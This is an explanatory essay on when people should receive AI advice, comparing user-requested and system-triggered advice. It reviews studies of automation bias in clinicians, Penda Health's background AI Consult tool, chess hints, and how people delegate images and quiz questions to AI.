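The contrast fits the claim that people who can't answer alone rarely catch a wrong answer. But the 90% doesn't measure how often people accepted the AI's answer, because a person who was wrong the first time could stay wrong by repeating their first answer, which may or may not have matched the AI's. Many would probably have done so without any advice. The 54% is better evidence of harm, because these people had given the right diagnosis minutes earlier. It also suggests that knowing the answer protects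 people less than the example assumes, though some of these first answers were probably lucky guesses among three options.

Participants were also less sure about the three photographs with wrong advice. Before seeing any advice, they rated their confidence at 3.2 out of 6 on these and 4.0 on the others. If they had been free to ask only when unsure, they would probably have asked about these three more often than the rest, and so received wrong advice more often than the AI's overall error rate suggests. But the researchers chose which diagnoses to falsify, so this result doesn't show where a real AI makes its mistakes. Participants did show one sign of caution, in that their confidence rose when the advice was right but stayed at 3.2 when it was wrong, even though they often followed it.

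To measure the damage that wrong advice does, researchers need to know how people would have done alone on the same cases. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes comparing people's accuracy before and after they see wrong advice. In existing studies, accuracy fell from 51% to 34% in judgements about art and from 51% to 44% in dermatology. An analyst who looked only at the final answers would see error rates of 66% and 56% and could blame the AI for all the errors, even though people had got about half of the cases wrong before they saw any advice.

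The same correction applies to the doctor in the worked example. The chatbot is wrong on 4 hard cases, and the doctor alone would get about 2 of them right. With the chatbot, the doctor accepts 90% of the wrong answers, or 3.6, and gets only 0.4 right. The advice therefore leads to 1.6 fewer correct prescriptions, which is less than half the number of accepted errors. People who can't answer a question alone are poor at catching an AI's mistakes, but those mistakes also replace fewer correct answers.

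When people can't judge an answer by its content, they may look for signs of doubt in how the advisor gives it, such as hesitation. An AI often shows no such signs. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) describes seven experiments with 52 to 113 people each. In most of them, participants watched a person or a machine decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern, and judged how confident the person or machine was. They judged the machine to be more confident even when its choices and response times were identical to the person's. The gap also appeared with general knowledge questions, but was smaller when the task was recognising emotions.

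Colombatto and Fleming add that people usually become less confident as tasks get harder, while some AI models show the opposite pattern. A user who interprets a chatbot's firm tone as they would a colleague's could therefore feel most reassured on hard tasks, where they should be most careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to follow automated advice, but found no study that had tested this directly.

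### Experience and wrong advice

If people need knowledge to catch an AI's mistakes, more experienced people should catch more of them. The mammography experiment in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong partly supports this. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that moderately experienced radiologists correctly rated only 25% of mammograms when the suggestion was wrong, barely better than inexperienced radiologists and far worse than very experienced ones. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the supposed AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

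Every mammogram in that experiment came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms without one. AuntMinnieEurope describes a 2026 experiment that avoided this problem, in which Filippo Pesapane's team had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms both with and without an AI. The team had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the AI's rating came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed 42% of the altered ratings and the two most experienced followed 30%. With only two people in each group, the difference may reflect the individuals more than their experience.

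Pesapane's team also had the radiologists read some cases before seeing the AI's rating, as supporters of choice recommend. This made almost no difference. The radiologists changed their answers to match 34% of the altered ratings, compared with the 36% they followed when they saw the AI's rating first.

The ear study had far more participants and measured everyone's accuracy without advice. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses on the three photographs where the advice was wrong.

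| Clinical experience | Alone | With wrong advice | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

Hedman and colleagues conclude that the AI misled less experienced people more often. This is true relative to what people knew, since students lost half of their correct answers and the most experienced doctors lost just over a third. But the most experienced doctors lost the most in percentage points. They stayed ahead mainly because they started with more correct answers, which suggests that experience helps people more by giving them the right answer initially than by helping them keep it. The study used only three photographs, so the result could change with different pictures.

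Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a different pattern when it compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly on the questions that the AI got wrong. When they saw the AI's answers, the tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and the public on 76%. The tutors seem to have resisted wrong advice better without knowing detectably more. However, in a version where the AI gave its reasons, as chatbots usually do, the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

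Even people with long experience can miss an AI's mistakes. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) found that ten screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, overlooked more cancers when an AI had failed to mark them. When the AI instead falsely marked mammograms of healthy women, the same readers did better than they had without it, correctly seeing no need for recall in 39% of readings, up from 21%.

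An example in AuntMinnie's report suggests a reason. The AI's false marks on one normal mammogram had suspicion scores of only 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on that mammogram without the AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. The AI was wrong on these hard cases, but its advice still seems to have helped, perhaps because it showed its uncertainty.

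Across medicine, the effect of expertise is less consistent than the mammography experiments suggest. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who used AI. Ten examined whether experts follow AI differently from non-experts; five found that experts followed it less often, and five found no clear relationship. Following AI less often helps only when the AI is wrong, and just two studies in the review reported that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 clinicians, which rules out all of the mammography experiments above. Small studies can produce large differences by chance, so the review gives reason to doubt that experience always protects people as much as it appeared to in the experiment by Dratsch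 and colleagues.

All these studies compare experienced people with inexperienced ones, but the selection argument is about one person who knows some cases well and others badly. When a specialist with 20 years' experience asks a chatbot about a case, the case is probably outside their usual work, where much of that experience doesn't help. Studies that give experts and novices the same cases may therefore overstate how well experts would catch mistakes on the cases they choose to ask about.

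### Where the other two views disagree

People who think that choice protects can accept that a doctor asks when unsure, and is unsure about hard cases, but still think the doctor can catch some of the AI's errors. Someone who asks knows that they are unsure, and may look harder at the answer or check it. Liu cites an experiment by Nair and colleagues in which misleading advice swayed people less when they had asked for it. Shaw and Nave have also studied how people treat answers from an AI they chose to consult. If asking for advice cut the doctor's acceptance of wrong answers on hard cases from 90% to 30%, accepted AI errors in the worked example would fall from 3.6 to 1.2. Total errors would fall from 8.4 to 6.0, still slightly more than the 5.7 with always-shown advice, because greater care on the consulted cases can't correct the doctor's mistakes on the others.

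Supporters of choice can also deny that the AI is wrong more often on hard cases. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes AI's abilities as a "jagged frontier", because AI can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. If many of a chatbot's mistakes fall on easy cases, a doctor who asks only about hard ones never sees those mistakes. This is why opt-in advice did better in the example when the chatbot was right on only 80% of easy cases.

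Users may not adjust much when they see such mistakes. Anthis and colleagues had 577 people watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams, in which it failed on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, knowing they would earn 50 cents for each success. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance.

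People who want the system to decide when to give advice don't think users know when they need help, though they can accept that the consulted cases are risky and that users miss many mistakes on them. The worked example assumes that the doctor recognises every hard case. If the doctor instead feels sure about 5 of the 20 hard cases and doesn't ask about them, accepted AI errors fall from 3.6 to 2.7 because the doctor sees less of the chatbot's advice, but total errors rise from 8.4 to 9.8. A hospital that tracked only the chatbot's errors would wrongly conclude that safety had improved.

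## The case that the system should decide when to give advice

A doctor who is sure of a wrong dose won't ask a chatbot about it, however good the chatbot is. People who want the system to decide when to give advice think this happens often, and that users ask too rarely and about the wrong cases. They would have software review every prescription in the background and show advice only when it is likely to help. The doctor wouldn't have to recognise when to ask, or to read a suggestion for every patient. But the software would have to predict which cases the doctor is likely to get wrong.

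### How a trigger works

The software first estimates the chance that the doctor is wrong. It can use the patient's record, the way doctors have handled similar patients or, if the doctor has already typed a dose, the dose itself. It then estimates the chance that its own answer is right. Advice helps when the doctor is wrong, the AI is right and the doctor accepts the correction. It does harm when the doctor is right, the AI is wrong and the doctor gives way. Putting these together gives:

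expected gain = P(person wrong and AI right) × P(accept correct advice) − P(person right and AI wrong) × P(accept wrong advice)

The software shows the advice if the expected gain passes a threshold. Designers set the threshold above zero because every interruption takes time and attention.

In an invented example, a doctor is wrong about 20% of patients with failing kidneys and an AI is wrong about 10%. If their errors are independent, then in 100 such patients the doctor is wrong and the AI right for 18, and the doctor is right and the AI wrong for 8. A doctor who accepts 80% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice would avoid 14.4 errors and make 3.2 new ones, a gain of 11.2. For routine patients, the doctor is wrong only 2% of the time. If the AI were still wrong 10% of the time, its advice would cause about 2.5 more errors per 100 patients than it prevented. If the AI were also wrong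 only 2% of the time, its advice would prevent about 0.8 more errors per 100 patients than it caused, but a designer might still decide that this didn't justify interrupting the doctor 100 times.

A simpler rule is to show advice whenever the AI and the person disagree. Designers can also have the AI decide most cases and hand the rest to a person.

### Learning when to advise

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) trained a model to decide when to advise people who were predicting whether a defendant released before trial would commit another crime or fail to appear in court, a task US judges face. They compared 6,250 predictions that people had made in an earlier experiment with a risk algorithm's predictions and the real outcomes. From these comparisons, the model learned to recognise when the algorithm's prediction would be closer to the truth than the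 person's. This single estimate replaces the two in the formula, and it leaves out how the person will respond and the burden of interrupting them.

They then recruited 1,096 people online, who each rated the risk for 50 defendants. Everyone gave their own prediction first. In four of the five groups, people could revise it whenever the algorithm's prediction appeared. The table shows how often the decision to show or hide that prediction was correct, and how accurate people's final predictions were (1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better).

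| When the algorithm's prediction appeared | Timing correct | Accuracy score | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| When the trained model expected it to help | 74.1% | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Exactly when it was closer to the truth | 100% | 0.825 | 0.79 |

People with the trained trigger did better than people who always saw the algorithm's prediction, despite seeing it for only 37% of defendants. The improvement was small, with squared error about 5% lower, and it depended on which kind of mistake is measured. If a predicted risk above 30% counts as "high", the trigger group wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% in the group that always saw the prediction. But it also rated 51% of those who broke their terms as low risk, compared with 42%.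 A court that worried most about new crimes might prefer to show the advice every time.

The last column may matter more for safety. People who always saw the algorithm's prediction gave it about the same weight as people usually give advice in judge-advisor experiments. People who saw it only some of the time gave it more than twice that weight, even when it appeared at random. Within the random group, people who happened to see it less often also gave it more weight. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, but say that their design can't isolate the cause of the gap between groups. If the effect is real, a system that decides when to give advice reduces how much wrong advice people see but makes them more likely to follow the wrong advice they do see.

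Selective advice also seems to have preserved more of people's own judgement. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and people who always saw its predictions almost stopped doing so too, even though people's predictions of zero were more accurate than their predictions on average. The trigger group, which received selective advice, still predicted zero 11% of the time.

None of the five groups could ask for advice. The experiment therefore shows that a trained trigger can beat constant or random timing, but it didn't test whether the trigger can beat letting users decide when to ask.

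### From a button to a background check

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has used both opt-in and system-triggered advice. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years and then work under supervision for a year. In February 2024, Penda gave these officers AI Consult, a tool built on a large language model. An officer who wanted feedback clicked a button in the patient's electronic record and chose what the feedback should cover.

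*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Penda and OpenAI, reports that when clinicians had to ask the system for advice, they did so in only about 60% of visits. They also often failed to act on correct feedback. Penda's staff saw the low use as a missed opportunity because they had checked 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe replies. Korom and colleagues attribute the low use to clinicians having to interrupt a visit to ask.

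This is evidence that people ask too rarely, but not that they ask about the wrong cases. Clinicians may have skipped the button mostly in simple visits, where it would have changed little. Korom and colleagues attribute the low use to effort, so a quicker button might have solved part of the problem.

Penda instead rebuilt the tool to run in the background from January 2025. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which returns one of three colours. Red, for safety-critical problems, opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Yellow, for moderate concerns, shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and green shows a tick. The clinician always makes the final decision.

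Penda's staff wrote the tool instructions with examples of each colour, rather than having it calculate an expected gain. They adjusted the instructions until a red alert was likely enough to be right, or the danger great enough, to justify interrupting the clinician. They also had to find the right moment for the check. They first ran it when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

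WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the kind of case supporters have in mind. Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest that she says she would have missed on any other day, and she credits AI Consult with helping. A specialist confirmed a heart defect in the child, who Njeri said would otherwise have just gone home.

Penda tested the new version by randomly giving it to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software logged its alerts without showing them. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

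In the main period, from March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7.2 fewer). Diagnostic errors fell by 32% in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, as one would expect if the alerts caused the improvement. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check of any kind came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it held steady among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Those with the tool seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared.

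The raters judged the clinicians' notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer notes, which may have looked better just because of their length. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. Among patients the clinics reached eight days later, 3.8% in the tool group didn't feel better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The comparison group had no AI advice, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the trigger and how much a well-used button would have achieved.

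In a later trial of patient outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's clinics and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment as failed if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

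Independent doctors again judged that clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The two studies are good evidence that background advice improves recorded decisions in these clinics, but nobody has yet shown that it makes patients healthier.

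### Flagging a problem or giving the answer

A system can prompt someone to think again without giving an answer. For example, the hospital's software could warn the doctor to recheck the dose without suggesting another one. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared these two kinds of help in chess, where computers play far better than people. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games. In some games, the software showed the best move at critical moments. In others, it flagged such moments but left the player to find the move, and in the rest it gave no help.

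Players did better with help than without it, whether the software named the move or only flagged the moment. They chose better moves when it named the move. But after following a named move, they made more mistakes on later moves and took longer to decide, which the researchers call the "uncharted waters" effect. They explain that being told the move interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort, so they were less ready for the moves that followed. Flagged moments made players think harder and play better afterwards.

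A flag alone gave strong players over 70% of the benefit of being told the move, while weaker players gained less from flags. A flag also gives the person no wrong answer to accept, an advantage that couldn't show up in chess because the software's moves were so reliable. But it helps only people who can solve the problem once they notice it. A flag is enough for a doctor who mistyped a dose, but not for one who doesn't know how the drug affects the kidneys.

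The expected gain should also account for what the person does next. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) argues that chess software that can help only once should recommend the move with the best prospects based on how that person will probably play afterwards, even if a champion would choose a different move. The experiment with human players assumed that they followed every recommendation exactly, but doctors don't always do so.

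### Adapting to people who rely too much

The formula uses the chance that a person accepts wrong advice, which differs greatly between people. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tried to measure this chance and adjust the AI's help to match. Participants had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to as many imaginary aliens as they could, solving a logic puzzle for each. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

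The researchers included easy puzzles on which the AI was deliberately wrong. After two of these, they could predict with 92% accuracy whether someone belonged to the half of participants who overrelied most. In a second experiment, with 526 people, the software then showed overreliers the AI's recommendation before they answered if the AI was certain, and no recommendation if it was uncertain. It showed the others every recommendation, sometimes only after they had given a first answer, because they could usually spot a wrong one.

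With this arrangement, overreliers scored 3 percentage points above the AI's own accuracy, compared with 3 points below when the recommendation always appeared first. Everyone else did about equally well under every arrangement, and the overall improvement across all participants was not statistically significant. The gain for overreliers also depended on the generous assumption that the AI was uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong, so hiding the uncertain recommendations hid every wrong one. In practice, a chatbot could be confidently wrong about a dose, and the system would still show its recommendation. A hospital would also have to decide whether it could safely test its doctors with false doses.

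The type of help people received also affected how they used it. Among people who didn't overrely on the AI at the start, those given personalised help later followed 41% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 18% for those given a random mix of help. A system that uses someone's early habits to decide when to give advice may need to keep measuring those habits.

### When no alert appears

If software warns a doctor about some doses, the doctor may assume that a dose without a warning is safe. Radiologists found far fewer cancers when an AI had failed to mark them, and a trigger could have the same effect on every case it doesn't flag. In an early version of Penda's software, the screen stayed blank when the model found no problem, and clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Penda added the green tick so that they wouldn't have to wait, but a tick looks even more like approval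 than a blank screen does.

That approval would often be wrong. Korom and colleagues report that the raters found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was green, and treatment errors in 33.6% of those where the last check of the treatment was green. The rates were 46.2% and 68.1% when the last check was red, so the colours were informative. But error rates for the choice of tests were about 30% whatever the colour. These figures include clinicians who never saw the colours, so they don't show that seeing green made anyone careless.

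Supporters can reply that total errors fell, so any false reassurance did less harm than the alerts prevented. This reply is strong for the Penda clinics, where errors were common, but weaker for experts who make few mistakes, because they have less to gain from alerts and could still become less careful when none appear.

### When people ignore alerts

Even an accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms if mistakes are rare. Suppose 5 of a doctor's 100 prescriptions have the wrong dose, and the software flags 90% of wrong doses and 10% of right ones. It will raise 4.5 correct alerts and 9.5 false ones, so the doctor may start dismissing alerts. If the hospital raises the threshold until the software flags 60% of wrong doses and 2% of right ones, most alerts will be correct (3 correct and 1.9 false), but two of the five wrong doses will go unflagged.

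Penda's staff met this problem in testing. Red alerts appeared too often for missing details in a patient's history, so the staff made the threshold more lenient. But people also ignore good alerts. In the later trial, independent doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and didn't follow the rest. The reviewers thought 72% of these responses were unjustified.

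The earlier study suggests that management can change this. In its first weeks, 35 to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues, and that share fell to 20% among those with the tool. Most of the reduction in errors came after this effort, so the results reflect the coaching as well as the trigger. In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain the weaker compliance.

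### When the person and the AI make the same mistake

The worked example assumed that the doctor's errors and the AI's were independent. Suppose instead that, for every 100 kidney patients, the AI's 10 errors all fall among the 20 patients the doctor gets wrong. Advice could then correct at most 10 of the doctor's errors instead of 18. For the 10 patients both get wrong, if the AI would have chosen the same wrong dose as the doctor, it raises no alert and the doctor sees a green tick.

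Something similar happened at Penda, where the tool failed to suggest a safer course in three of the incidents that staff reported during the first study. One involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and another involved a positive test result that the clinician had missed. The tool also receives only what the clinician types. In three other incidents, no alert could have helped because the notes lacked the necessary detail or the patient left before treatment was complete.

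Supporters of triggers can answer that letting doctors choose when to ask offers no protection here either, since a doctor who asks the same AI will get the same wrong dose. A separate check can help, such as a simple program that looks up whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. But a doctor who asks already has doubts and may still open the drug guide after reading the chatbot's answer, while a doctor who was sure of the dose and then sees a green tick has no reason to open it.

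## Do people ask on the right cases?

A doctor who asks a chatbot only when unsure will correct a wrong dose only if they doubt it and the chatbot suggests a better one. The three positions differ on how often each condition holds.

### Handing images to an AI

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) had 449 people online classify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. Participants chose among ten labels for each photograph, with example pictures for every label, and earned five cents per correct answer. The AI was an image classifier that labelled 77 of the 100 correctly.

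One group classified the images alone. Another group had an extra button, shown among the labels, that handed the image to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but never saw its answer, which counted as theirs. The researchers also calculated what would happen if the AI did the delegating. They paired it with each of 146 people who had classified every image, and had it hand the person any image for which its estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

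| Who classified the images | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI alone | 77.0% |
| The AI, delegating to people | 87.0% |

The button added little, and the difference could be due to chance. People would have earned more by handing over all 100 images. They could still help the AI, which gained ten points by passing them the images it was unsure about, and only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. But when people chose which images to pass on, they missed most of this potential gain.

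The researchers measured each image's difficulty by the share of people working alone who got it right. On the 59 easier images, which at least 70% got right, people delegated more to the AI as difficulty rose, from a fitted rate of about 2% for an image that everyone got right to about 18% for one that 70% got right. On the 41 harder images, the fitted rate was almost flat, at 17 to 19%, so people were about as likely to delegate an image that a fifth of people got right as one that two thirds got right.

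People might have delegated badly because they had no good strategy, because they disliked using the AI or because they didn't know which images they were getting wrong. A second study, with 453 people, was designed to separate these explanations. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated freely, as before. Another was advised to delegate every image they rated below 4. For the last group, the software delegated those images automatically.

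| Group | Images delegated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Free to delegate | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Advised to follow the rule | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Software applied the rule | 33.5% | 77.5% |

The advice more than doubled the delegation rate, so people weren't reluctant to use the AI. But it added only 1.9 points, which could be chance. Applying the rule automatically added 2.7 points, which was only just statistically significant. Neither group did detectably better than the AI alone, and people still didn't delegate according to difficulty on the harder images. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people delegated badly because they lacked self-knowledge, or "metaknowledge".

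### What the certainty ratings add

The certainty ratings complicate that conclusion. Among people who delegated freely, the answers they kept were right 43% of the time at a certainty of 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. Their accuracy doubled from the lowest rating to the highest, so they knew a good deal about which of their answers to trust.

The two results can both be true because they use the ratings differently. The percentages pool all the kept answers, so they can rise just because people felt sure about easy images and got them right. When the researchers instead averaged the certainty ratings for each image, certainty rose with accuracy on the easier images but was unrelated to it on the harder ones. People could therefore tell easy images from hard ones, but not which of the hard images were hardest. Some hard images probably made everyone hesitate, while others looked so much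 like something else that people confidently chose the wrong label.

Someone deciding whether to ask mainly needs to tell easy cases from hard ones. A doctor who asks about every difficult patient has little need to know which one is the most difficult. The 13% of answers that were wrong despite a certainty of 4 are a more serious problem, because a person who asks only when in doubt would never have asked about them.

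The AI alone is also a high standard, since it was more accurate than the average person. With the rule applied automatically, people got 77.5% right, compared with 71.7% for those who worked alone on the same images in the first study. Handing over a random third of the images would have added only about 1.8 points, because the AI was 5.3 points more accurate than people. The 5.8-point gap suggests that people's doubts helped identify which images to hand over, although the two groups took part in separate studies.

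The rule might have helped more if the AI had been more accurate on the images it received, or people on the ones they kept. If people were right on 87% of the images they kept, as they were on those they rated 4 in the free group, then the AI was right on only about 59% of the images it received, since overall accuracy was 77.5%. That is well below the AI's usual 77%, and handing over an image rated 3, which people got right 68% of the time, may then have done more harm than good. If the AI was instead right on 77% of the images it received, people were right on only about 78% of those they kept. Fügener and colleagues suspect that some people in this group claimed a certainty of 4 to stop the software taking the image away, which would have lowered their accuracy on the images they kept. The truth may well lie between these two cases. If so, what looks like poor self-knowledge is partly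 due to the AI doing worse on the images people doubted.

Delegating, unlike asking, also leaves people no chance to reject the AI's answer. Someone who delegates an image they would have labelled correctly gets it wrong whenever the AI does. If they ask instead, they can keep their own answer, and they may recognise the right label when the AI suggests it. The experiments therefore probably understate how much people gain by asking when in doubt. They also leave out the risk that someone who asks may abandon a right answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

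### When people know what they don't know

Carlebach's *On the uses of confidence judgements to guide behaviour* (2020) exam.ined when people ask for advice, rather than when they delegate. In one experiment, 25 people repeatedly saw two boxes of dots for 150 milliseconds and judged which held more. They rated their confidence, then chose between a longer look and advice from a virtual adviser. Their confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, which rose from 61% on the least confident sixth of trials to 91% on the most confident.

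Surprisingly, people asked for advice most often when they were most confident. They met six advisers, whose accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, but nobody told them which advisers were good or whether their own answers were right. Carlebach suggests that people were testing the advisers, since someone who is sure of an answer can use it to judge the adviser's accuracy. The timing supports this, because confidence predicted requests only in the first half of each adviser's block of trials, when people still had more to learn about the adviser.

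In another experiment, with 50 people, half learned each adviser's accuracy in advance, so they didn't need to test the advisers. They tended to ask slightly more often when their confidence was low. Everyone who declined advice got a second look at the dots, so the experiments show which kind of help people preferred but not whether they would have sought help at all.

The doctor might test a new chatbot in the same way, by first asking about doses they already know. These questions don't improve any prescriptions, but they are the safest ones to ask because the doctor can recognise a wrong answer. However, they only test the chatbot on easy cases, so a chatbot that passes may still be unreliable on the cases where the doctor will later depend on it.

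Experienced quiz players showed better self-knowledge than the people who classified images. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which nine teams, with 23 players in all, worked with AI teammates. On some questions, the team agreed on its own answer, saw the answers of two AIs, and then gave a final one. The players always saw the AIs' answers without having to ask, but the researchers recorded how confident each team was beforehand, which shows when it would have had reason to ask.

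| The team's first answer | Confident | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 632 | 34 |
| Wrong | 178 | 820 |

A team that asked the AI only when unsure would have asked about roughly half of these questions, and would have been wrong on 96% of those without help. It would not have asked about another 178 questions where it was confident but wrong, which made up 18% of its errors.

The format probably explains much of the difference between the quiz and the images. A quiz question comes without a list of possible answers, so players who can't name a composer know that they can't. With a list, someone who can't tell two breeds of dog apart can still pick the more familiar one and feel fairly sure. Quiz players also have years of practice at judging whether they know an answer, because on other questions they must decide within seconds whether to respond, and they lose points if they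 are wrong.

A doctor who can't recall the dose of a rarely used drug will know to look it up, but one who clearly remembers a dose that has since changed gets no warning that they need to.

### Doctors and students

Diagnosis is more like classifying images than answering quiz questions, because a plausible diagnosis nearly always comes to mind. In 2013, Meyer and colleagues gave 118 general physicians in the US four written cases to diagnose. The physicians were right on 55.3% of the two easier cases and 5.8% of the two harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

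Before seeing the final test results, the physicians could say what else they wanted, such as more tests, a second opinion, a referral or reference materials. CRICO's *Bold and Wrong* reports that they generally did not seek more tests or consultations for the harder cases. Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013) quotes the researchers' conclusion that physicians may not request extra resources "when they most need it".

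Physicians did ask for reference materials more often on the harder cases. This was the one exception, and it may be the most relevant result for chatbots. Looking something up is quick and private, while a referral takes time and shows a colleague that you are stuck. A chatbot is closer to a reference book in both respects, so doctors may ask it for help more readily than they would ask a specialist. Still, the evidence comes from only four written cases, and two of them were so hard that nearly everyone failed.

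Rheumatologists in *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy* had similar trouble telling their good answers from their bad ones. On average, they put their chance of being right at 61% when the correct diagnosis was among their top three and 55% when it wasn't. That six-point gap is too small to help a doctor much in deciding which patients to ask the AI about.

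The same problem arose earlier with tutoring software, which often lets students decide when to see a hint. Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger found that high school students using a geometry tutor of this kind tended to wait a long time before asking for a hint, then skipped to the most specific one. The students rarely opened the glossary. Some of them may not have realised they needed help. But students who go straight to the most specific hint may also just want to finish the exercise, and being better at recognising when they need help wouldn't change that.

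Research on younger children also suggests that noticing doubt and acting on it are separate skills. Coughlin and colleagues found that preschoolers asked for help more often when they felt unsure in a visual task. Nelson and Fyfe found that children in first to third grade asked for help with mathematics problems about equally often however confident they were. In a clinic, having to interrupt their work could similarly keep clinicians from asking when they are unsure, as it seems to have done in Nairobi when they had to click a button for advice.

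### Where the AI does well and badly

Asking the AI about a case you would get wrong doesn't help if the AI gets it wrong too. For the image experiments, Fügener and colleagues calculate that somebody who picked the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it would reach 89.9% accuracy, which means both were wrong on the remaining 10.1% of images. Combining this with the accuracy of people alone and the AI alone gives the following breakdown for an average person and 100 images.

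| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 58.8 | 12.9 |
| Person wrong | 18.2 | 10.1 |

The AI was wrong on 36% of the images that the person got wrong, and on 18% of those the person got right. People who warn that choosing when to ask concentrates the risk of AI errors are therefore correct about this task. But asking about exactly the images that the person got wrong would still have corrected 64% of those mistakes.

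The results from the quiz tournaments are more favourable. Gor and colleagues took the questions on which teams saw the AIs' answers and sorted them by how often people and AIs got them right.

| Type of question | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harder for people | AIs more accurate by over 20 points | 45% |
| Harder for the AIs | People more accurate by over 20 points | 11% |
| Hard for both | Both right less than 40% of the time | 18% |
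| Balanced | All other questions | 26% |

Questions on which the AIs had a large advantage were two and a half times as common as questions that neither the teams nor the AIs could answer. When teams were unsure or had no answer, the AI was right in 73% of cases, so they usually got a better answer than their own. But they adopted an AI's answer in 96% of those cases, so they must often have accepted wrong answers too.

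These shares depend heavily on how the organisers chose the questions. The writers wanted questions on which people and AIs could help each other, and they succeeded by targeting known weaknesses on each side, such as exact recall for people and indirect cultural references for AIs. A doctor's patients aren't selected this way. The AIs also used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. A stronger AI would get more of these questions right, but its remaining mistakes could still fall mostly on questions that people also find hard.

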